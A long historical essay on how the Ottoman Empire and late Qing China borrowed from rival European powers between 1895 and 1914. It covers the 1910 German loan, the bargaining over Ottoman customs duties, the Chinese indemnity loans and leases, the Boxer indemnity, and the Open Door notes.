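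In the summer of 1910 Cassel advised Djavid to settle with the French and promised to help if the talks failed. In September Cassel provisionally agreed with the grand vizier, Hakkı Pasha, to lend £6 million that year and £4 or 5 million the next if the French government had not admitted the Crédit Mobilier bonds by October 1.

Cassel probably could not have raised the money alone. He had taken £2 million of the 1909 loan, and four-fifths of that had come from Paris. He went to Berlin to look for partners, but the Deutsche Bank received him coldly.

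The British government was a bigger obstacle. Britain and France had settled their colonial disputes in 1904 and were working together against Germany. As early as June 1910, before the loan talks broke down, the Foreign Office had proposed to keep London's financiers out if the French refused to list the bonds because of the terms of the Bagdad Railway. On October 4 a senior official told Cassel and Henry Babington Smith, who ran the National Bank, that preserving the understanding with France was a basic principle of British policy. British ministers, unlike the French government, had no legal power to keep the bonds off the exchange, but they did not need it because Cassel would not act against their wishes.

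The Foreign Office told Djavid that it objected to the Bagdad Railway as a threat to British trade in Mesopotamia. He replied that only the Ottoman government could judge whether the railway was good for the empire. Babington Smith wrote bitterly on October 7 that the Turks would come to see British policy as an appendage of French policy, and that it might be better to wind up his bank.

Yet in March Babington Smith himself had told Cassel that the National Bank, the Imperial Ottoman Bank and perhaps the Deutsche Bank should agree to restrain Ottoman spending, because otherwise competition would win out over good sense. Lenders who compete for a borrower may lend it more than it can repay, as the bankers of the 1860s and 1870s had done. The French conditions would have been easier to defend as a way to prevent this if the French had not also demanded orders for their factories.

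American bankers offered about a million pounds, far less than the ministry needed. In Paris, *Le Temps* wrote that Turkey would come back to France for a loan because "London does not want to, Berlin cannot."

### The price of the German loan

Karl Helfferich of the Deutsche Bank came to Istanbul and agreed on a loan with Djavid within about two weeks of the break with France. The German emperor had directed that the money should come without conditions, to keep the Ottoman Empire from falling permanently under British and French domination. German officials had been less accommodating to Bulgaria, blocking a loan because it did not bring orders for German industry.

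The Spectator (1910) reported that the German banks took bonds with a face value of £T7.04 million at 84 percent, with an option on another £T3.96 million. They also advanced cash against Treasury bonds. The Ottoman government paid the costs of the issue, which reduced the net price to about 82 percent. The Crédit Mobilier had offered 86 percent net, and the Imperial Ottoman Bank would reportedly have paid more if Djavid had accepted the French conditions.

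The bonds brought in about £T5.77 million at 82 and would have brought in about £T6.05 million at 86, so avoiding control conditions cost the treasury roughly £T280,000. *The Times* estimated the cost at £T240,000 or more, and *The Spectator* used the same figure. That is exactly four points on £T6 million, the first installment of the Crédit Mobilier loan, so the *Times* correspondent may have compared the offers on that amount. The government paid about 4.9 percent a year on the cash it received and would have paid about 4.7 percent on the French offer.

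Earle, however, describes the German terms as almost identical to those of the French syndicate. He relied heavily on a memorandum that Djavid, who had negotiated the loan, wrote for him in 1923. Both loans did pay 4 percent and had the same security, which may be what Earle meant. The net prices that newspapers printed in the week of the contract are more specific. Hüseyin Cahid, who strongly supported the German loan, also admitted at the time that it was less profitable than the French one, but he thought the matter had become a question of honor.

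The Spectator thought the government was buying its freedom "rather dearly". But £T280,000 was about 3 percent of that year's deficit, and the empire would have paid it only once. Foreign officials were harder to get rid of, as Djavid knew from the Debt Administration. The government also suffered when French banks advised their customers to sell Ottoman bonds and prices fell in Paris and London.

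Having one lender outside the Anglo-French understanding allowed the Ottomans to avoid French auditors, but they did not get the best price because by November no other bank was bidding against the Germans. The German banks could probably have charged more, since four points was a modest premium for a borrower with no other lender. But they and their government also wanted influence in Istanbul, where Germany's reputation had suffered since the revolution.

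### Asking the powers for a higher customs duty

The government still needed more revenue and asked the powers to let it raise import duties from 11 to 15 percent. The German ambassador told ministers in November 1910 that Germany would not oppose the increase, but this was of little use unless the other powers also agreed.

Britain sought concessions in return for consenting to higher Ottoman taxes. In the spring of 1910 it asked the Ottomans to grant British financiers a railway concession from Bagdad to Basra, near the Persian Gulf. In May the foreign secretary, Edward Grey, told his ambassador to explain that Britain "will not agree to any addition to the taxes" until the Ottomans considered the request favorably. When the Ottomans refused, Grey asked for at least 55 percent of the Bagdad–Basra section of the German railway and for the right to build and control a port at Kuwait.

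Grey also said that Britain would approve nothing without French and Russian agreement, so the Ottomans could not settle the matter with Britain alone. He could argue that British merchants would pay a higher duty to help finance a German railway into a region where they traded. But the demand for a share of the railway shows that he was also using the duty to get something he could not easily have got otherwise.

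In July 1910 Djavid went to London with two counteroffers. Either an international company would build the line beyond Bagdad, on terms acceptable to Cassel and the Deutsche Bank, or the Ottoman state would build it. British officials suggested that they might allow the higher duty until April 1914 on roughly these terms, if the other powers agreed and the sultan gave up his veto over borrowing by British-occupied Egypt. The talks ended when the loan negotiations collapsed.

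The Ottomans tried again on March 7, 1911. They proposed that an Ottoman company build the line to Basra, with their own government providing 40 percent of the capital and German, French and British investors providing 20 percent each. The next day Grey told the House of Commons that he would not consent to the higher duty, because the Ottomans had not clearly guaranteed the protection of British trade.

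The Deutsche Bank then gave the Ottomans something to bargain with. In a convention of March 21, 1911, the Bagdad Railway Company gave up its right to build beyond Bagdad and any claim to further Ottoman revenues. The government could now give the southern section to a new, internationally owned company, as long as the Deutsche Bank got as large a share as any other foreign group. The bank kept the main line to Bagdad and gained a branch to Alexandretta, on the Mediterranean, where it would also build a port.

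Britain asked for less in July 1911 than it had in 1910. Grey now wanted British, French, German, Russian and Ottoman investors to hold equal shares in the Bagdad–Basra line. He also wanted British ships and goods to be free of Ottoman tolls on the waterway between Basra and the Gulf. The Ottomans would not let Russians into a railway the empire needed for defense, or give British shippers privileges that others lacked. Then a Franco-German confrontation over Morocco and an Italian invasion of Tripoli interrupted the talks until 1913. Britain and its partners lost little by waiting, since their exporters went on paying 11 percent duty.

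### The agreements of 1910–1914

By 1913 the Ottomans were in a much weaker position. They had lost Tripoli to Italy and most of their European territory to the Balkan states, and three wars had emptied the treasury. They needed both a large loan and the higher duty. The powers had also begun to settle their quarrels over the railways among themselves.

| Agreement | Parties | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
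| Potsdam, November 1910 | Germany and Russia | Russia stops opposing the Bagdad Railway; Germany recognizes a Russian sphere in northern Persia |
| Anglo-Ottoman treaties, from July 1913 | Britain and the Ottoman Empire | Britain supports the higher duty; the railway stops at Basra; a British-led company gets river shipping in Mesopotamia |
| Franco-German convention, February 1914 | French and German banks and governments | Northern Anatolia and Syria become French railway spheres; the area along the Anatolian and Bagdad lines becomes German |
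| Anglo-German convention, June 1914 (initialed) | Britain and Germany | Britain stops opposing the railway and supports the higher duty; Germany accepts Britain's position on the Gulf |

The Potsdam agreement came as a shock in Istanbul. It provided for a branch line through Ottoman territory to meet a Russian line from Tehran, and an Istanbul newspaper complained that the text did not mention the Ottomans, "as if we had no connection with that line". The Ottomans did gain from the agreement, because much of the French opposition to the railway had originally been due to Russian objections.

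The Ottomans negotiated the British treaties themselves. Hakkı Pasha spent almost four months in London and reached a full agreement in May 1913. Britain recognized the sultan's formal authority over Kuwait, and in return he promised not to interfere there. Two British directors would join the board of the Bagdad Railway Company, and the line would not go beyond Basra without British consent. Lord Inchcape, a shipping magnate, would set up a company with the exclusive right to run steamers on the Tigris, the Euphrates and the waterway below Basra for sixty years. Ottoman investors could provide half of its capital.

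Ottoman resistance and the Deutsche Bank's retreat had led Britain to drop its claim to 55 percent of the southern railway. But the Ottomans still gave up a lot for permission to tax imports, and the river monopoly limited future competition in a region the railway would not reach for years.

The Ottomans also encouraged the Franco-German settlement. They had asked the Imperial Ottoman Bank and the Deutsche Bank to negotiate, and Ottoman diplomats took part in the talks in Berlin. They probably reasoned much as Abdulhamid had when he welcomed the merger of French and German railway bids in 1899. They could get neither a French loan nor a higher duty while France and Germany were in dispute over the railways.

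Under the convention of February 15, 1914, each bank promised not to seek railway concessions in the other's sphere and not to obstruct its lines. Both sides also agreed to take steps to increase Ottoman revenue, at least enough to pay for all the railways they planned, and to build their lines at a similar pace with similar subsidies. The Deutsche Bank would buy the French holdings in the Bagdad Railway for 69.4 million francs in Ottoman government bonds. The bankers and the two foreign ministries all signed the same document.

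This agreement not to compete left the Ottomans with fewer options. Before 1914, ministers who disliked a French proposal for a railway in Syria could ask the Germans, but now the Deutsche Bank had promised to stay out. The convention treated loans in much the same way. According to Earle, the two banks had a tacit understanding that the Imperial Ottoman Bank would get the next big Ottoman loan. In 1914 it did, for about $100 million at 5 percent, more than three times the size of the German loan of 1910, and the underwriters expected a good profit.

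French companies also received concessions for more than 2,000 miles of railway, many in districts that they had surveyed since 1911. In the House of Commons, Mark Sykes, a Conservative member who had traveled widely in the Ottoman Empire, called the concessions attached to the loan "more brazen and more fatal than any I have seen". He claimed that the French lines in Syria already took detours of miles to avoid profitable traffic and collect more subsidy. Sykes was a critic of the French, and Britain was seeking concessions of its own. Still, the Ottoman government had shown that it would pay heavily for French goodwill. In June 1910 it had granted a French company a line in western Anatolia with a guarantee of 18,800 francs per kilometer, the highest in the empire's history. The French government blocked the Ottoman loan a few months later anyway.

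Rival foreign interests also agreed to share the Mesopotamian oilfields, on which Abdulhamid had sold only a short option. In 1914 they combined in the Turkish Petroleum Company, in which British groups held half the shares and the Royal Dutch Company and the Deutsche Bank each held a quarter. The British and German ambassadors then jointly asked for the oil rights in the provinces of Mosul and Bagdad, and in June the Ottoman government promised them to the company.

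The division of the empire had one advantage for the Ottomans. Once the powers had agreed on who would build where, they had less reason to block one another's projects or to demand compensation for them, and Britain and France were ready to support the higher duty. Russia consented to the French railways near the Black Sea, provided that the whole network was not finished before Russia's own strategic lines in the Caucasus.

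But a power that the others left out could still press the Ottomans for a share. Italian politicians wanted a railway sphere near Adalia, in southern Anatolia. When Britain won an extension of its line from Izmir, Italy's ambassador asked for a concession too. He said that otherwise his government would keep the Dodecanese islands, which it had occupied during the war over Tripoli and was supposed to return. The Ottomans refused to grant a concession in exchange for islands that were already theirs.

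By July 1914 the Ottomans had the French loan and promises of support for a higher duty, but the duty had not been raised. The British and German governments had not yet signed their convention when war broke out in Europe.

### The gold of October 1914

The war gave the Ottoman government more leverage over the powers than it had held in decades. Germany wanted its army, and Britain, France and Russia wanted it to stay neutral. In September ministers announced that they would abolish the capitulations. The ambassadors of both sides, including Germany's, protested. No power could spare the ships or soldiers to enforce its objections, and in October the government raised the customs duty to 15 percent without their consent.

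Djavid thought the empire should go on like this. He and his allies argued that a neutral Turkey could trade with everyone, and that the powers would be too exhausted after the war to threaten it. Enver Pasha, the war minister, believed Russia would take Istanbul if it won, and that only a German victory would make the empire safe. He had already helped negotiate a secret alliance with Germany, signed on August 2, but the government delayed entering the war because it had not finished mobilizing and had no money.

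In September the ministers asked Germany for £T5 million in gold. German officials at first offered to send only a small part before the empire joined the war. Germany's bargaining position weakened after its defeat on the Marne and Austria-Hungary's defeats in Galicia, because it now needed the Ottomans to draw Russian and British troops away. In October it agreed to deliver £T2 million before the empire entered the war. The agreement effectively committed the empire to fight, because Enver and his allies had promised that the fleet would attack Russia once the gold arrived.

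The last of the German gold reached Istanbul on October 21, 1914. Eight days later the Ottoman fleet, under a German admiral, shelled Russian ports on the Black Sea. Djavid and three other ministers resigned. Russia, Britain and France declared war, and the Ottoman government, which had borrowed in both Paris and Berlin earlier that year, could now borrow only from Germany and its allies.

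## China's indemnity loans and the competition for concessions, 1895–1901

Chinese officials had long called the kind of policy that Abdulhamid followed "using barbarians to control barbarians". For centuries it had meant paying or persuading one people on the empire's northern frontier to fight another, which cost less than a large army. In the nineteenth century officials began to apply the policy to Europeans. It could work if the foreigners wanted different things and the court had something to offer them. By 1895 China had lost its best fleet and had little money, so it could offer mainly railways, ports and the chance to lend it money.

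### Li Hongzhang and the intervention of 1895

Li Hongzhang, who had managed much of China's diplomacy since the 1870s, relied on this policy more than any other official of his time. In April 1895 he signed the Treaty of Shimonoseki, which ended a disastrous war with Japan. China gave up Taiwan and the Liaodong Peninsula, with its naval base at Port Arthur, and promised to pay 200 million taels of silver, each worth about three shillings. Kočvar's *Germany, China, and the Way to the Boxer Uprising* (2014) puts the central government's total income in 1893 at 89 million taels, of which 22 million came from maritime customs.

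Six days after the signing, Russia, Germany and France told Japan to give Liaodong back. Japan did so in return for another 30 million taels. Li cooperated with the three powers, but they had their own reasons to act. Russia did not want Japan on the mainland near its planned railway to the Pacific. According to Kočvar, Germany joined chiefly to keep Russia and France from drawing closer without it.

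Li resented Britain's refusal to help China during the war. He also needed a success, because his enemies at court accused him of treason and called for his murder. He turned for protection to Russia, which had suggested the intervention.

### The first two loans and the bank agreement of July 1895

China had seven years to pay the indemnity, but Japan would waive the interest if China paid in full within three. China could do that only by borrowing abroad.

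French, German and British banks first discussed a joint loan, which would have left China with a single offer. According to Imykshenova (2024), in *Russian Imperial “Fictions” of 1895-1910*, the Banque de Paris et des Pays-Bas invited the Russian finance minister, Sergei Witte, to take part because it expected the loan to interest Russia politically. France and Russia then went ahead without the German and British banks. In July 1895 six French and four Russian banks lent China 400 million francs, or about £15.8 million, at 4 percent. The capital was French, and Russia mainly contributed a guarantee.

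*The Chinese Loan*, a Press Association telegram of that month, gives the other terms. China pledged its customs revenue and would repay the loan over 36 years, with no early repayment allowed in the first fifteen. It also promised not to take another loan before the end of the year. Investors in Paris applied for fifteen times the amount on offer there.

At about the same time, the British Chartered Bank charged China 6 percent on a loan of £1 million. The Russian guarantee explains much of the difference, just as the British and French guarantee had made the Ottoman loan of 1855 cheap. Russia guaranteed the loan because it was competing for influence in Beijing, so in this sense competition did lower the cost of borrowing.

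People outside China suspected that Russia would want something in return. Hansard records that on June 11, 1895, the British member of Parliament Gibson Bowles asked whether China had promised Russia "territorial or other advantages" for the loan. On the day the loan was signed, Witte proposed a new Russo-Chinese Bank with the right to seek railway concessions anywhere in China. French and Belgian banks supplied most of its capital, but Witte insisted on five Russian directors and three French ones.

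The British government was slow to respond. *The Foreign Office and the First Chinese Indemnity Loan, 1895* (1973) attributes this to a tradition of leaving overseas lending to the banks, which had worked well when British finance had few serious competitors. The banks acted before the government did, and on July 27, 1895, the Hongkong and Shanghai Banking Corporation (HSBC) and the Deutsch-Asiatische Bank, a German bank founded for business in China, agreed to share equally all loans to the imperial government and the provinces. Fitzpatrick (2024), in *Globalization or Empire?*, quotes the agreement's rule that any business "must be dealt with jointly," though if one bank declined a loan, the other could make it alone.

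Under the agreement, China could no longer ask Berlin for a better price than London's, but it now had a group of lenders strong enough to compete with the French and Russians. In March 1896, once the ban on new borrowing had expired, HSBC and the Deutsch-Asiatische Bank lent China £16 million at 5 percent, also secured on customs revenue.

At 4 percent, China would have paid £160,000 a year less in interest on that loan. It probably accepted the higher rate partly to avoid owing its whole indemnity debt to one pair of allies. The new lenders also required China to keep the existing organization of its maritime customs for the 36 years it would take to repay the loan. The customs was a Chinese government service with many foreign staff under a British inspector-general, Robert Hart.

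Both lending groups had political aims. The British minister in Beijing, Claude MacDonald, thought Britain and Germany should work together against the "exclusion policy" of Russia and France. "United, England and Germany were strong, disunited powerless," he said in January 1897.

### The secret alliance with Russia

Russia had been building the Trans-Siberian Railway since 1891. A route to Vladivostok through Manchuria, in northeastern China, would be about 550 kilometers shorter than one that stayed in Russia. The head of the Russian foreign ministry's Asian department warned that Russia would have to occupy the region to protect the line and that other powers might respond by dividing China. Witte thought he could control northern China by economic means, and the tsar supported him.

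In April 1896 the Russian envoy asked the Zongli Yamen, China's foreign office, to approve the line but did not get its consent. Li was then on his way to the coronation of Tsar Nicholas II. A Russian emissary met him in Egypt and brought him to Russia before he could visit any other European capital.

*British Interests and the Struggle of Russia and France for Leases and Spheres of Influence in China* (Skřivan and Skřivan 2021) reconstructs Li's talks with Witte and the tsar. Li first asked that China build the Manchurian section with its own money and on the European gauge, so that Russian trains could not run straight through. Witte replied that China did not have the money. The tsar told Li that Russia wanted no territory and needed the railway to send help if Japan attacked again. Li would not give the concession to the Russian state, so Witte obtained it for the Russo-Chinese Bank.

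The secret treaty of June 3, 1896 allied Russia and China against Japan for fifteen years and allowed the railway. A contract signed in September created the Chinese Eastern Railway Company, which was private only in form. Its founders reserved 700 of its 1,000 shares for the Russian government and the rest for the bank's French shareholders. The Chinese government appointed the president, but Russia ran the trains and set the freight rates. The company paid no taxes, acquired mining rights, and carried Russian troops and war supplies free.

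The Chinese Eastern Railway Company was to own its line across Manchuria for eighty years. China could buy the line after thirty-six, but Witte estimated that this would cost at least 700 million roubles, about two and a half times the war indemnity. Abdulhamid got much better terms for the Baghdad Railway from the Deutsche Bank in 1903, when he was dealing with Germany, a distant power with no army on his border.

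Li may have taken a bribe. The historian Boris Romanov, whom Imykshenova cites, wrote that the Russians promised him three million roubles and never paid two million of them, while Witte denied that they had paid him anything on this occasion. But Li had other reasons to want the alliance, since Britain had disappointed him and he expected another Japanese attack. Money did not always make him compliant either. When a Russian envoy came to Beijing in 1897 to ask for a branch line south to a Korean port, Li lost interest in the request once he was paid.

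The treaty was a poor example of "using barbarians to control barbarians", because it gave one power a large advantage and no other power a reason to defend the arrangement. It was secret, so the other governments had to guess at its terms. In October 1896 the *North China Herald*, a Shanghai newspaper, published an alleged convention between Russia and China that was probably never signed. The following June MacDonald asked Li whether China had let Russia fortify Jiaozhou Bay, Port Arthur and the nearby port of Dalian. Li truthfully denied it, and said that giving up those places would bring similar demands from the other powers and might lead to the division of China.

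### The leases and railways of 1897–98

In November 1897 attackers killed two German missionaries in the northern province of Shandong, and two weeks later German marines occupied Jiaozhou Bay. Germany had wanted a naval base in China for some time. In August its emperor had obtained the tsar's approval to take Jiaozhou, promising to support a similar Russian move elsewhere.

China agreed that warships from its ally Russia could spend the winter at Port Arthur, hoping that they would offset the Germans, and it let British ships in as well. The Russian squadron arrived on December 19. Two British cruisers followed on December 25, and the Russian commander did not object.

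On March 3, 1898, Russia asked China to lease it Port Arthur, Dalian and the southern part of the Liaodong Peninsula, territory it had made Japan return three years earlier. The emperor and the Empress Dowager Cixi, who dominated the court, refused at first, probably on the advice of British and Japanese diplomats. According to Witte's memoirs, Li Hongzhang then received 500,000 roubles and another official 250,000, and the two went to persuade them. The bribes may have hastened the decision, but the Russian fleet was already in the harbor. China signed the lease on March 27.

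No other power was willing to fight Russia over Port Arthur. The British prime minister, Lord Salisbury, told his ambassador that he did not object to a Russian commercial harbor in the north, but he objected to Port Arthur because it was useless for trade and would look like "a standing menace to Peking". When Russia took it anyway, the British cabinet decided to ask for a base across the strait at Weihaiwei.

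| Power | What it obtained in 1898 | What it was responding to |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Jiaozhou for 99 years and two railways in Shandong | The murder of the missionaries |
| Russia | Port Arthur, Dalian and a railway to them | The German lease and earlier Japanese gains |
| France | A lease at Guangzhouwan and a railway to Yunnan, both in the south | The gains of the other powers |
| Britain | Weihaiwei and more land around Hong Kong | The Russian and French leases |

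Each grant to one power gave the others an argument for demanding their own. The Russian foreign minister told the British ambassador that what "was allowed to Germany and to Japan, could not be denied to Russia". Under most-favored-nation clauses, commercial rights granted to one power had long passed to the others, and diplomats now treated harbors in much the same way. Abdulhamid had faced similar demands, but he could usually meet them by granting another railway concession rather than a naval base.

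Historians disagree about who began the scramble. Kočvar blames Germany, which took a harbor by force in one of China's core provinces, whereas earlier French and British gains had been in remote border areas. Skřivan and Skřivan think Russia had already begun it with the railway of 1896 and would have occupied Port Arthur whatever Germany did. Before the Germans landed in November 1897, the Russian government had already considered taking a port. But Witte opposed the occupation of Port Arthur, and the German landing made it easier for his rivals in the cabinet to overrule him.

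The powers also divided up the railways, which reduced China's choice of builders. *Foreign Financial Control in China* (Overlach, 1919) explains that a sphere usually had two legal foundations. China promised one power not to hand a region over to any other, and then two powers promised not to seek concessions in each other's regions. In April 1898 Britain accepted Shandong as a German sphere and agreed not to connect Weihaiwei by rail with the province's interior. In the *Exchange of Notes Between the United Kingdom and Russia* (UK Treaty Series, April 1899), Britain agreed not to seek railway concessions north of the Great Wall, and Russia agreed not to seek them in the Yangtze basin. China was not a party to either agreement.

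Beijing could still look elsewhere for a railway loan, but a banker who wanted his government's support would not bid against a power that his government had promised not to compete with. In 1899 the United States, which had no sphere of influence in China, asked the powers that did to keep trade in their spheres open to everyone.

### The third loan

While Russian ships were at Port Arthur, China still owed part of the indemnity and had until May 1898 to pay it without interest. Two governments offered to help it pay.

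In December 1897 Witte proposed a Russian loan of £16 million. In return he wanted a monopoly of railways, mines and factories in Manchuria, Mongolia and northern China, a railway to a port of Russia's choice on the Yellow Sea, and a Russian as the next inspector-general of customs. The British offer, according to the newspaper report *Terms for Loan to China*, was £12 million at par for fifty years. China would pay 4 percent, or £480,000, a year, including repayment of the principal, which would have made the effective interest rate only about 3.2 percent. China would also open the southern town of Nanning to British trade.

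China accepted neither the British nor the Russian loan offer, although having rival offers seemed ideal for a borrower. Britain warned it against the Russian loan, and Russia objected to the British one. Refusing both powers was risky, but China could not borrow from one unless the other tolerated it. Each had tried to replace the other as lender, and together they left China closer to needing the consent of both than to choosing between them.

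China went back to HSBC and the Deutsch-Asiatische Bank, which agreed to another £16 million in early 1898.

| Indemnity loan | Lenders | Interest rate | Cash received per 100 of debt | Interest as share of cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 1895, 400 million francs | French and Russian banks | 4% | About 94 | 4.3% |
| March 1896, £16 million | HSBC and Deutsch-Asiatische Bank | 5% | 94 | 5.3% |
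| Early 1898, £16 million | HSBC and Deutsch-Asiatische Bank | 4.5% | 83 | 5.4% |

The third loan had a lower interest rate than the second but was slightly more expensive, because China received much less cash from it. For £12 million in cash, the bankers' terms cost over £250,000 a year more in interest than the British government's offer would have.

*Chinese Bonds for European Investors* (Moazzin 2022) concludes that competition among foreign bankers let China borrow cheaply until it had pledged all its customs revenue as security, after which it had to accept the market's terms. The figures broadly support this, though the Russian guarantee also did much to lower the cost of the cheapest loan. For the third loan, China pledged the likin, an internal transit tax, of several districts. It could abolish the pledged likin only if the two banks agreed and received an equal claim on higher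 customs duties. This condition complicated later negotiations over likin and the tariff.

By borrowing from banks, China avoided most of the concessions that Britain and Russia had sought in return for a loan, but Britain still demanded compensation for the refusal of its loan. In February 1898 China promised not to give any part of the Yangtze region to another power, and to keep a British inspector-general of customs as long as British trade with China exceeded that of every other country. It also agreed to open its inland waterways to foreign steamers.

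Historians disagree about whether the banks were tools of their governments. Fitzpatrick criticizes Moazzin for treating them as fairly apolitical businesses, pointing to how closely the foreign offices worked with them. The third loan partly supports both views. HSBC and its German partner lent after two governments had failed to agree terms with Beijing, and they asked for security rather than ports. But their government connections protected them from competition, and the British legation was obtaining political concessions at the same time.

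### The Boxer indemnity

In 1899 and 1900 the Boxers, a popular movement that began in Shandong, attacked Christian missionaries, Chinese converts and railways. Kočvar thinks German interference in the province worsened the unrest. In the summer of 1900 the Boxers and imperial troops besieged the foreign legations in Beijing, and Cixi's court declared war on the powers. An army from eight countries captured the capital in August.

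The powers negotiated the peace together, and eleven of them shared the indemnity they imposed in September 1901. It came to 450 million taels, or about £67.5 million, roughly twice what Hart had expected and much more than the three earlier loans combined. *Modern China's financial obligations and strategies, 1901–1925* (Chang and Kao, 2023) puts the total at 982 million taels with 4 percent interest over thirty-nine years. That averages 25 million a year, more than China's customs revenue in 1893.

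This time China could not play lenders off against each other. The sum was too large for any bank to advance, so China owed the money directly to the governments and gave them bonds for it. As security, the governments took the salt tax, the inland customs at the treaty ports, and whatever other customs revenue was not already pledged to earlier loans.

The powers also let China raise its import duties, but only to the 5 percent that the treaties already allowed. The duties were fixed sums for each type of goods, and rising prices had reduced them to less than 5 percent of the goods' value. The extra revenue went toward the indemnity. Agreement among the powers removed the usual obstacle to a higher tariff, but they agreed for their own benefit as creditors.

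China collected its taxes in silver, but its debt was fixed in gold currencies. Silver lost value after 1901, and for several years China paid at the old exchange rate of three shillings to the tael. The powers then demanded another 8 million taels to cover their losses. Chang and Kao think China had legal grounds to refuse, because an annex to the peace settlement listed its annual payments in taels. Instead the government borrowed from HSBC and paid. By then, according to a study that Fitzpatrick cites, payments to foreign creditors took more than half of what Beijing demanded from the provinces and the customs.

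### Sun Yat-sen on having many masters

Sun Yat-sen, who led the movement to overthrow the Qing and later headed the Chinese Nationalist Party, argued in a lecture on February 3, 1924, that China would have been better off as the colony of a single power. In the lecture, published in *San Min Chu I*, the Three Principles of the People, he called China a "sub-colony", ranking below Japanese-ruled Korea and the French colony of Annam, in Vietnam, and said that Chinese people comforted themselves by calling their country a semi-colony. He took the prefix in "sub-colony" from chemistry, as in hypophosphorous acid, and another translation, *The Principle Of Nationalism* (2024), uses "hypo-colony".

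Sun's main example was famine relief. If disaster struck Korea, he argued, Japan would regard relief as its duty, and Koreans would expect it. When famine struck northern China a few years before the lecture, none of the treaty powers felt responsible. Foreigners in China collected donations, and Chinese people thanked them for their generosity. Sun also thought economic control was harder to resist than political control. When the powers sent some twenty warships to Canton, the public was furious, but nobody protested about decades of foreign control over the tariff.

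Sun was right that divided control can leave nobody with a reason to look after the country. A single ruler loses tax revenue when its colony grows poorer. A power that was owed one-eleventh of a fixed indemnity, and whose merchants paid a low duty, had much less to lose from Chinese poverty as long as the payments arrived. But Sun offered no evidence of how much relief Japan or France gave. He also compared China with Korea to rouse nationalist feeling, although Korea had lost its government, its army and its right to make treaties.

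China kept all three, and they proved financially valuable. In 1917 it entered the First World War on the side of Britain and France. Its new allies let it suspend its Boxer payments to them for five years and agreed that it owed nothing more to Germany and Austria-Hungary. Chang and Kao write that China regained control of its tariff in 1930. Korea, which was controlled by a single power, remained a colony until 1945.

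According to Sun, the powers never partitioned China because their populations were still too small to absorb it and because the revolution of 1911 showed them that the Chinese would resist. The revolution cannot explain why they held back in 1898, when China was much weaker than in 1895 and had just leased out its best northern harbors. The Boxer uprising may have had some of the effect that Sun attributed to the revolution, since it showed how difficult an occupation could be.

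Rivalry among the powers was probably at least as important in preventing partition. In January 1898 Witte told the British ambassador that if their countries came to an understanding, "our rule would be law in the Far East". Britain, which had more trade to lose from a division than any other power, declined. A partition would have needed the agreement of every power strong enough to spoil it, so the involvement of several powers, which kept China's tariff low, also protected most of its territory.

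That protection was weakest in Manchuria, where Russia already had a railway and a naval base. It sent in its army during the Boxer crisis and kept troops there despite the other powers' protests, until Japan defeated it in 1905.

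## The Open Door notes and China's appeal to the United States, 1899–1910

By the summer of 1899 Germany, Russia, France and Britain all had leased harbors in China and spheres of influence around them, while the United States had neither. It sold China about $14 million worth of goods that year, only 1.1 percent of its exports. But sales had been $6 million five years earlier, according to the reference work American Foreign Relations, and cotton and oil exporters expected to sell much more. They worried that a power might set up customs houses in its sphere and tax American goods more heavily than its own.

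The plan for preventing this came mostly from a British employee of the Chinese government. Alfred Hippisley had worked in China's maritime customs since 1867, and in June 1899 he was visiting his wife's family in Baltimore. She was an old friend of the wife of William Rockhill, who advised the secretary of state, John Hay, on East Asia. Chung-tung Chang's *China's Response to the Open Door, 1898-1906* (1973) follows the letters that Hippisley and Rockhill exchanged that August. Hippisley thought the United States should accept the spheres as facts, along with the exclusive railway and mining rights in them. No power had yet claimed the right to charge its own customs duties in its sphere, so he suggested getting all of them to renounce that right before any of them claimed it. Rockhill wanted to go further and pledge American help in keeping China's territory intact. Hippisley replied that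 this was too much for a president as cautious as William McKinley.

Chang thinks Hippisley was probably worried about the customs service as well as trade. A Russian or German customs house would have cut into the revenue China had pledged to its foreign lenders.

### What Hay asked the powers to promise

Hay dated his notes September 6, 1899, and sent them first to the American embassies in Berlin, London and St. Petersburg. France, Italy and Japan received theirs before the end of the year. Hay, in *Open Door Notes, 1899*, asked Germany to give three assurances about its sphere and to help obtain the same ones from the other powers:

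1. It would not interfere with any treaty port or existing foreign interest in its sphere or leased territory.
2. The Chinese treaty tariff would apply to all goods passing through ports in the sphere, whatever their nationality, unless the ports were free of duty. The Chinese government would collect the duties.
3. It would not charge other nations' ships higher harbor dues than its own. Nor would it charge other nations' goods higher railway rates than its own subjects' goods paid over the same distance.

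The promise about railway rates mattered because a railway could cancel the benefit of an equal tariff by charging twice as much to carry foreign cotton, and Russia set the rates on the Chinese Eastern Railway.

Hay did not ask any power to give up its leases, its sphere, or its monopoly on building railways and digging mines within that sphere. He told Britain that the United States would "in no way commit itself to a recognition of exclusive rights", but he did not challenge those rights. An American exporter could hope to ship flour on a German railway in Shandong at the rate Germans paid, but an American banker had no claim to finance the railway. Hay also took China's low treaty tariff for granted.

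### The powers' replies

Wood (1921), in *The Genesis of the Open Door Policy in China*, prints the replies to the notes and finds that only Italy's was unconditional. Chang counts Italy's as conditional too, but the disagreement hardly matters because Italy had no sphere of influence in China.

| Power and date of reply | What it promised | Conditions and omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, November 30, 1899 | Equal trade in Weihaiwei, in future leases and in present and future spheres | Other powers must do the same; the land leased next to Hong Kong is left out |
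| France, December 16, 1899 | Equal duties, dues and railway rates in its leased territory | All interested powers must do the same; its sphere is left out |
| Japan, December 26, 1899 | General assent | All the other powers must accept |
| Russia, December 30, 1899 | A free port at Dalian; no customs privileges for Russians in Chinese ports outside the leased territory | Other powers must make a similar declaration; harbor dues and railway rates are left out |
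| Italy, January 7, 1900 | General assent | None, according to Wood |
| Germany, February 19, 1900 | Equal treatment in its Chinese possessions | Only as long as other governments do the same |

Britain had long championed equal trade in China, but according to papers from the Public Record Office, the prime minister, Lord Salisbury, at first wanted to keep leased territory out of the declaration. The main difficulty was the land behind Hong Kong that Britain had leased in 1898. The American ambassador, Joseph Choate, feared that if Britain openly exempted it, other powers would "insist upon the same limitation" for their own leases. He suggested that Britain name Weihaiwei and any future lease in the declaration and not mention Hong Kong. In the file reproduced in hkintexts' *CO885-6*, Salisbury accepts the suggestion.

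Russia's reply was the least satisfactory. In *Count Mouravieff to Mr. Tower*, the Russian foreign minister pointed out that his government had already made Dalian a free port. He reserved the right to draw a customs line elsewhere in the leased territory, without saying whose tariff would apply behind it. Wood considers the reply a subtle rejection. He also retells a story from Hay's letters, in which Mouravieff first told the American ambassador that Russia would do whatever France did, perhaps expecting France to refuse. When France accepted, Mouravieff lost his temper and insisted that Russia would never bind itself in that way.

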